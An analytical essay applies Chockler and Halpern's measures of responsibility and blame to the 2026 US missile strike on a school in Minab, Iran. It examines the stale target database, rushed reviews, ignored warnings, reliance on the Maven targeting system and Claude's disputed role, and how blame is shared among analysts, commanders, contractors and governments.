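The safest rule, under which any flag stops the strike, also gives everyone the most responsibility when a strike goes wrong. This seems right, since each of them could have prevented the deaths alone. But if all three had raised flags, each would be responsible for saving the school only to degree 1/3, because two of them would have had to stay silent before its survival depended on the third.

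### What each person believed

The degree of responsibility doesn't depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern imagine a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the other nine have 0. But none of them knew who had the live bullets, so it would be strange to blame one and not the rest.

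Chockler and Halpern therefore define a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility she should have expected to bear, given what she believed before she acted. To calculate it, we multiply her degree of responsibility in each situation she thought possible by the probability she gave that situation, then add the results. Each marksman thought he had one chance in ten of holding the live rifle, so each one's degree of blame is 1/10.

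In the school case, suppose that one flag is enough and that each party expects no flag from the others. The officer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the building is civilian. If it is, her silence has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the civilian deaths. If it is a barracks, no civilians die and the degree is 0. Her blame is therefore 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0, or 0.05. The analyst noticed something like a playground in one of the pictures and thinks the chance is 40 per cent, so his blame is 0.4, eight times hers, although they are equally responsible.

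The measure gives a worse answer when people rely on one another. Suppose the officer also thinks that if the building were a school, somebody else would be 90 per cent likely to raise a flag. She then expects her silence to matter only one time in ten, and her blame falls to 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.005. If the analyst thinks the same, his falls to 0.04. Everyone's blame shrinks because everyone assumed that another check would catch the mistake, even though that assumption makes it more likely that a school will be bombed. Software makes it easier to assume this, because automation bias leads people to believe that the machine would have warned them.

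Chockler and Halpern offer a partial remedy with the example of a doctor whose patient dies after he gives her a drug, not knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If we use the beliefs he had at the time, his blame for her death is 0. But the danger is well documented, and a lawyer could argue that he should have known about it and checked her blood pressure. If we use the beliefs he would have had after checking, his blame is high. Similarly, an officer's low estimate should not reduce her blame if she left the latest pictures of the school unopened.

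The formula does not determine what the officer should have known. Somebody has to decide how many pictures a careful officer would open, and the people involved usually disagree about that.

The degree of blame also doesn't measure what anybody deserves. Chockler and Halpern say that they deliberately left out intentions and alternatives, which they think moral judgement needs. For example, President Truman was certainly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but to judge his decision we would also need to consider what else he could have done. Two officers who accept the same 5 per cent risk get the same degree of blame, 0.05, even if one is trying to stop a rocket launch and the other just wants to finish the target list quickly. An officer who secretly hoped that the building was a school would also get 0.05.

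### Does the machine take a share?

Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility can add up to more than 1. This differs from how people often talk about a disaster, as if there were a fixed amount of blame and blaming the machine left less for everyone else. When one flag is enough, the program, the analyst and the officer each have a degree of 1. If we remove the program from the story, the analyst and the officer still have a degree of 1 each, so showing that the program also failed doesn't reduce their responsibility.

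Under some rules, adding a machine can reduce each person's degree of responsibility. Suppose an army used to cancel a strike only if both the analyst and the officer objected, and now requires the program to object as well. Each person's degree falls from 1/2 to 1/3, but whoever made this terrible rule can be blamed for making it.

The program's own degree of responsibility shows only that it was a cause. If the program had scored the building as 30 per cent likely to be civilian, someone could put 0.3 into the blame formula, but this would not make the program an appropriate target of blame. A smoke alarm with a flat battery would also get a high degree of responsibility for a fire that nobody noticed.

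American courts also resist treating blame for an injury as a fixed sum. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Chockler and Halpern point out that under a standard legal principle, the presence of another wrongdoer who was also a cause does not reduce either one's responsibility. If Billy has no money, the owner can often recover the full $100 from Suzy.

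The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides a fixed total among players according to what each contributes, so it could give shares of blame that add up to one. Chockler and Halpern mention that Halpern was working on a definition of this kind. In the school case, the Shapley value would give each check 1/3 whichever rule the army used, because the checks are interchangeable. Without the program, the analyst and the officer would get 1/2 each. An army could therefore lower its officers' share by buying software, which is a good reason not to insist on a fixed total.

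Chockler and Halpern also suggest giving more weight to larger contributions, for example when one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch, another dumps 100, and the porch collapses. But a real strike may involve both an outdated file and a hurried review, and nobody knows how to measure their contributions in the same way.

### The strike on Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that two American missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children.

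Other counts differ. In March, Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 deaths, Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) at least 168, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) at least 175. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gave about 180. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counted at least 157 dead and 95 wounded in an assessment it updated in October. A United Nations fact-finding mission also reported 157 dead, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Because these two later counts agree, 157 is the best figure for now, though it may be too low.

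The school building was once inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite pictures show a wall separating it from the compound by 2016, Military Times reports, citing Amnesty International. The school had its own entrances by early 2016 and a play area by 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It also had a local business listing and a website with dozens of photographs of the pupils, which Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes.

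At least one American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool in 2019, but that tool wasn't connected to the database the military uses to develop targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. Its replacement is years late, and government auditors had pointed out long-standing faults in 2020. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry, which still described an IRGC facility.

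NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, citing the New York Times, says that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite pictures that did not show the school. This is puzzling, because a commercial picture from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The officials may have had a worse picture, or they may have had one that showed the changes and not recognised the school. Those would be different mistakes, possibly made by different people.

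### The last chances to stop it

US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a list of preselected targets. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), Centcom's lawyers examine the list, and human reviewers would normally have looked at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack. If they had seen anything odd, they would usually have asked for a computer comparison of old and new pictures, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Military experts told Albergotti that Centcom would have removed the target if anyone had identified it as a school.

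The armed forces also have an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that a former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip this check on the first day of a campaign. Nobody has publicly established whether Centcom used it at Minab.

The military had little time to check its targets. In the last days of February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that this left less time to finalise targets. The military had also cut its specialists in protecting civilians, and they never reviewed the site.

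According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three people told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had displayed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for the sake of "expediency". The sources said that this contributed directly to the strike. If they are right, this was worse than haste, because the danger was shown on the screen rather than hidden in an unconnected database.

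### What Maven and Claude did

American planners were using the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. It combines satellite pictures, drone video and other intelligence, suggests targets and helps planners choose weapons. It is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg's sources said the school was among the sites Maven recommended for the first day.

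The role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, inside Maven is harder to establish. Military Times says that Claude ranked targets "semi-autonomously" by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for striking them. The Decoder says that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) makes the weaker claim that Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Albergotti says that it quickly scans and summarises relevant documents.

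Some of these accounts may attribute to Claude what other parts of Maven did. None of them establishes that Claude processed the file on the school. Even if it did, a model summarising a file that described a naval base would probably have described a naval base too.

Maven's general record does not settle the matter either. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in bad conditions such as poor weather, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. These figures would matter a great deal if Maven had mistaken a bus for a missile launcher, but the error at Minab was in the file, which had the right location for the building and the wrong use.

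The other sort of failure happened in October 2019, when American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The passengers were farm labourers on their way home. Two of them died, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim.

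At Barisha the software added something to what people had seen, and a commander then had to decide quickly what it meant. Shabibi also examined American strikes in Somalia and found no evidence that introducing Maven there had reduced harm to civilians. His article's title links the introduction of AI to an increase in harm. That link is weak evidence that the software caused the deaths, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Maven arrived, and the military still keeps secret which strikes used it. But the record gives little support to the claim that Maven makes war safer for civilians.

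### Humans or AI?

Reporters have given two apparently different accounts of who was at fault. In March, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, blamed humans, not AI. They said analysts had missed changes in the pictures or had failed to put public information about the school into the database. Albergotti argued that AI probably would not have made this error, because a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

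In September, Bloomberg's sources, including officials directly involved in the Pentagon's investigation, said that over-reliance on AI was one of several causes, along with the old data, the rush and the staff cuts. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that some Centcom staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

Bloomberg's sources were closer to the evidence and spoke after investigators had done most of their work, so their account deserves more weight. But it contradicts the March account less than the headlines suggest, because relying too much on AI is a human mistake, and both sets of sources agree that the database was wrong before any software used it.

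The March account is wrong to treat "humans" and "AI" as alternatives. An internet search would have revealed the school only if somebody had set up the system to run one. The fact that software could have caught the mistake does not excuse people who wrongly believed it was already checking for such mistakes.

People may have suspected AI early because its use was unusual, and people tend to pick out unusual events as causes. For this reason, *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) discusses a refined definition of causes that allows for what is normal. Target databases had contained old entries before, and The Decoder reports that some of the target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. But a chatbot company's model in a targeting system was new, and it was already in the news because of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

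Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what part Claude had played in the strike. Manson and Chang quote him in *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school* as calling it "a really terrible thing to happen". He said that the use of Claude had not violated the company's policies, and that he believed its principle that "a human makes the final decision" had been obeyed. He considered policy basically a matter for military decision makers.

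A supplier can't easily be sure that a customer followed a rule without knowing what the customer did. Amodei may well be right that a person made the final decision. The Centcom commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, says that humans kept that authority, and The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that no reporting shows an AI system deciding on its own to attack. But the principle sets no minimum for how much the person must know or how long they must have to decide, so someone who approves a recommendation because they assume Maven has checked it is also making the final decision.

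AI can give officers more time to think about each target, but Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of Project Maven, worried that ambitious officers would use the time to approve more targets.

### The unpublished investigation

The Pentagon knows more about this than anyone else, but it has said very little. Some of its staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to Bloomberg's sources. In March it opened a formal investigation, led by a general from outside Centcom, which was to include interviews with everyone involved, from the planners to those who carried out the strike. Lawmakers say that the general submitted a first version in April and that Centcom has held it ever since, according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent.

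In July, Associated Press (2026) noted that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released any findings. That month President Trump, who had earlier suggested that Iran was at fault, told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials intended to release the report after the elections at the earliest. The elections were on 3 November, and as of early December the Pentagon does not appear to have released it.

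The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of finishing it. The requirement might not achieve much if the Pentagon keeps saying, as it did in October, that the investigation is still going on.

### Whom each finding would implicate

Nobody outside the investigation can calculate anyone's degree of blame for Minab, because that requires knowing what each person believed, and the leaks describe groups rather than individuals. But Minab seems to resemble the version of the invented case in which one flag was enough, provided that the flag reached the target list. If so, each person who could have corrected the list and didn't may be fully responsible in Chockler and Halpern's sense, however many others also failed.

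The analyst who flagged the problem in the 2019 note is probably the least blameworthy of those who handled the intelligence, unless it was also the analyst's job to get the note into the main database. The colleagues who later reviewed the building without changing its entry have more to explain, though some may have had only old pictures and no reason to order new ones. The New York Times reports that Iran's navy had not historically been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplied the data. That may excuse an analyst whose managers had assigned her to Iran's missiles instead, but the managers would have to justify their choice.

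Blame for the unconnected databases extends to people who may never have heard of Minab. Any official who knew about the faults in 2020 and had the budget to repair them could have foreseen that an old entry would eventually send a missile to the wrong place. Comparing the target list with a public map would have cost little, so failing to do it looks careless under Learned Hand's rule, which weighs the cost of a precaution against the risk of leaving it out. But perhaps no single official had both the knowledge and the budget, in which case the blame would belong mainly to the organisation.

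If CNN's sources are right about the warnings, the officials who ignored them have the weakest defence, because they had been told the intelligence was old. They might say that the platform produced so many warnings that staff had stopped noticing them. That would shift some of the blame to whoever designed the warnings, but a commander who knew that her staff were ignoring them should have slowed the work down.

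The finding of over-reliance on AI points first to the Centcom staff who expected Maven to find outdated intelligence. How much they are to blame depends on where they got that idea. If they were told in training or by Palantir's salespeople that Maven did this, they have a reasonable excuse, but the people who told them don't. If they assumed it, their excuse is much weaker. The finding is hard to reconcile with CNN's report, because staff can hardly complain that the software didn't warn them if it did warn them. CNN's sources may have meant a platform other than Maven, which the Pentagon's report could presumably clarify easily.

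The short deadline implicates more senior people, up to whoever in the administration demanded so many strikes so soon. They didn't choose the school, but anyone who orders 1,000 strikes in a day knows that some of the information will be wrong and has to decide how much checking to give up for speed. A desperate defence against an invasion might have justified the hurry, but the United States and Israel chose when this war would start, so their leaders would need another reason why the checks could not have taken another week. Whoever cut the civilian-protection staff would also have to explain who was supposed to do that staff's work.

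Hindustan Times reports that Palantir denies it was responsible for the data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and says there is no evidence that its software failed. Palantir has since built tools that look for facts that would disqualify a target, according to a source who spoke to Bloomberg. That suggests such tools were feasible, but it doesn't prove that leaving them out was careless. American courts generally refuse to treat a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, partly because companies might otherwise be afraid to make repairs. The case against Palantir would be stronger if its engineers had known that users expected Maven to check the age of the data and had not corrected them.

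Anthropic would be at fault only if Claude contributed to the strike, for example with a summary that left out the date of the intelligence, and the company knew of that weakness but didn't warn the Pentagon. No published account shows either. Amodei probably doesn't know how the military used Claude, since the company cannot see what its customer types, but he accepted this when he sold the model for this sort of work.

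The people who launched the missiles probably have the best excuse. A Tomahawk flies to the coordinates it has received, and the launch crew may be hundreds of kilometres away with no view of the building. They could reasonably assume that someone had checked the target, because the military assigns that job to other people.

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes. EconoTimes quotes the mission as saying the strike on the school amounted to "making a civilian object the object of an attack", while Hindustan Times quotes a finding of "indiscriminate attacks" that also covers another strike that day. The difference would matter in a criminal trial, because an officer who sincerely thought she was attacking a naval base did not intend to attack a school, and the leaks so far describe people who thought it was a base. The United States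 may owe the families reparation even if prosecutors can't find anyone to charge.

Iran's government may deserve some blame too. The laws of war require governments to keep military sites away from civilians as far as they can, and the school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the strike, thought the school's location was the main problem. But even if Iranian officials put the school in a foolish place, that would not make it a lawful target. Nor would it reduce the Americans' responsibility, because the school's wall and playground had been visible from space for years.
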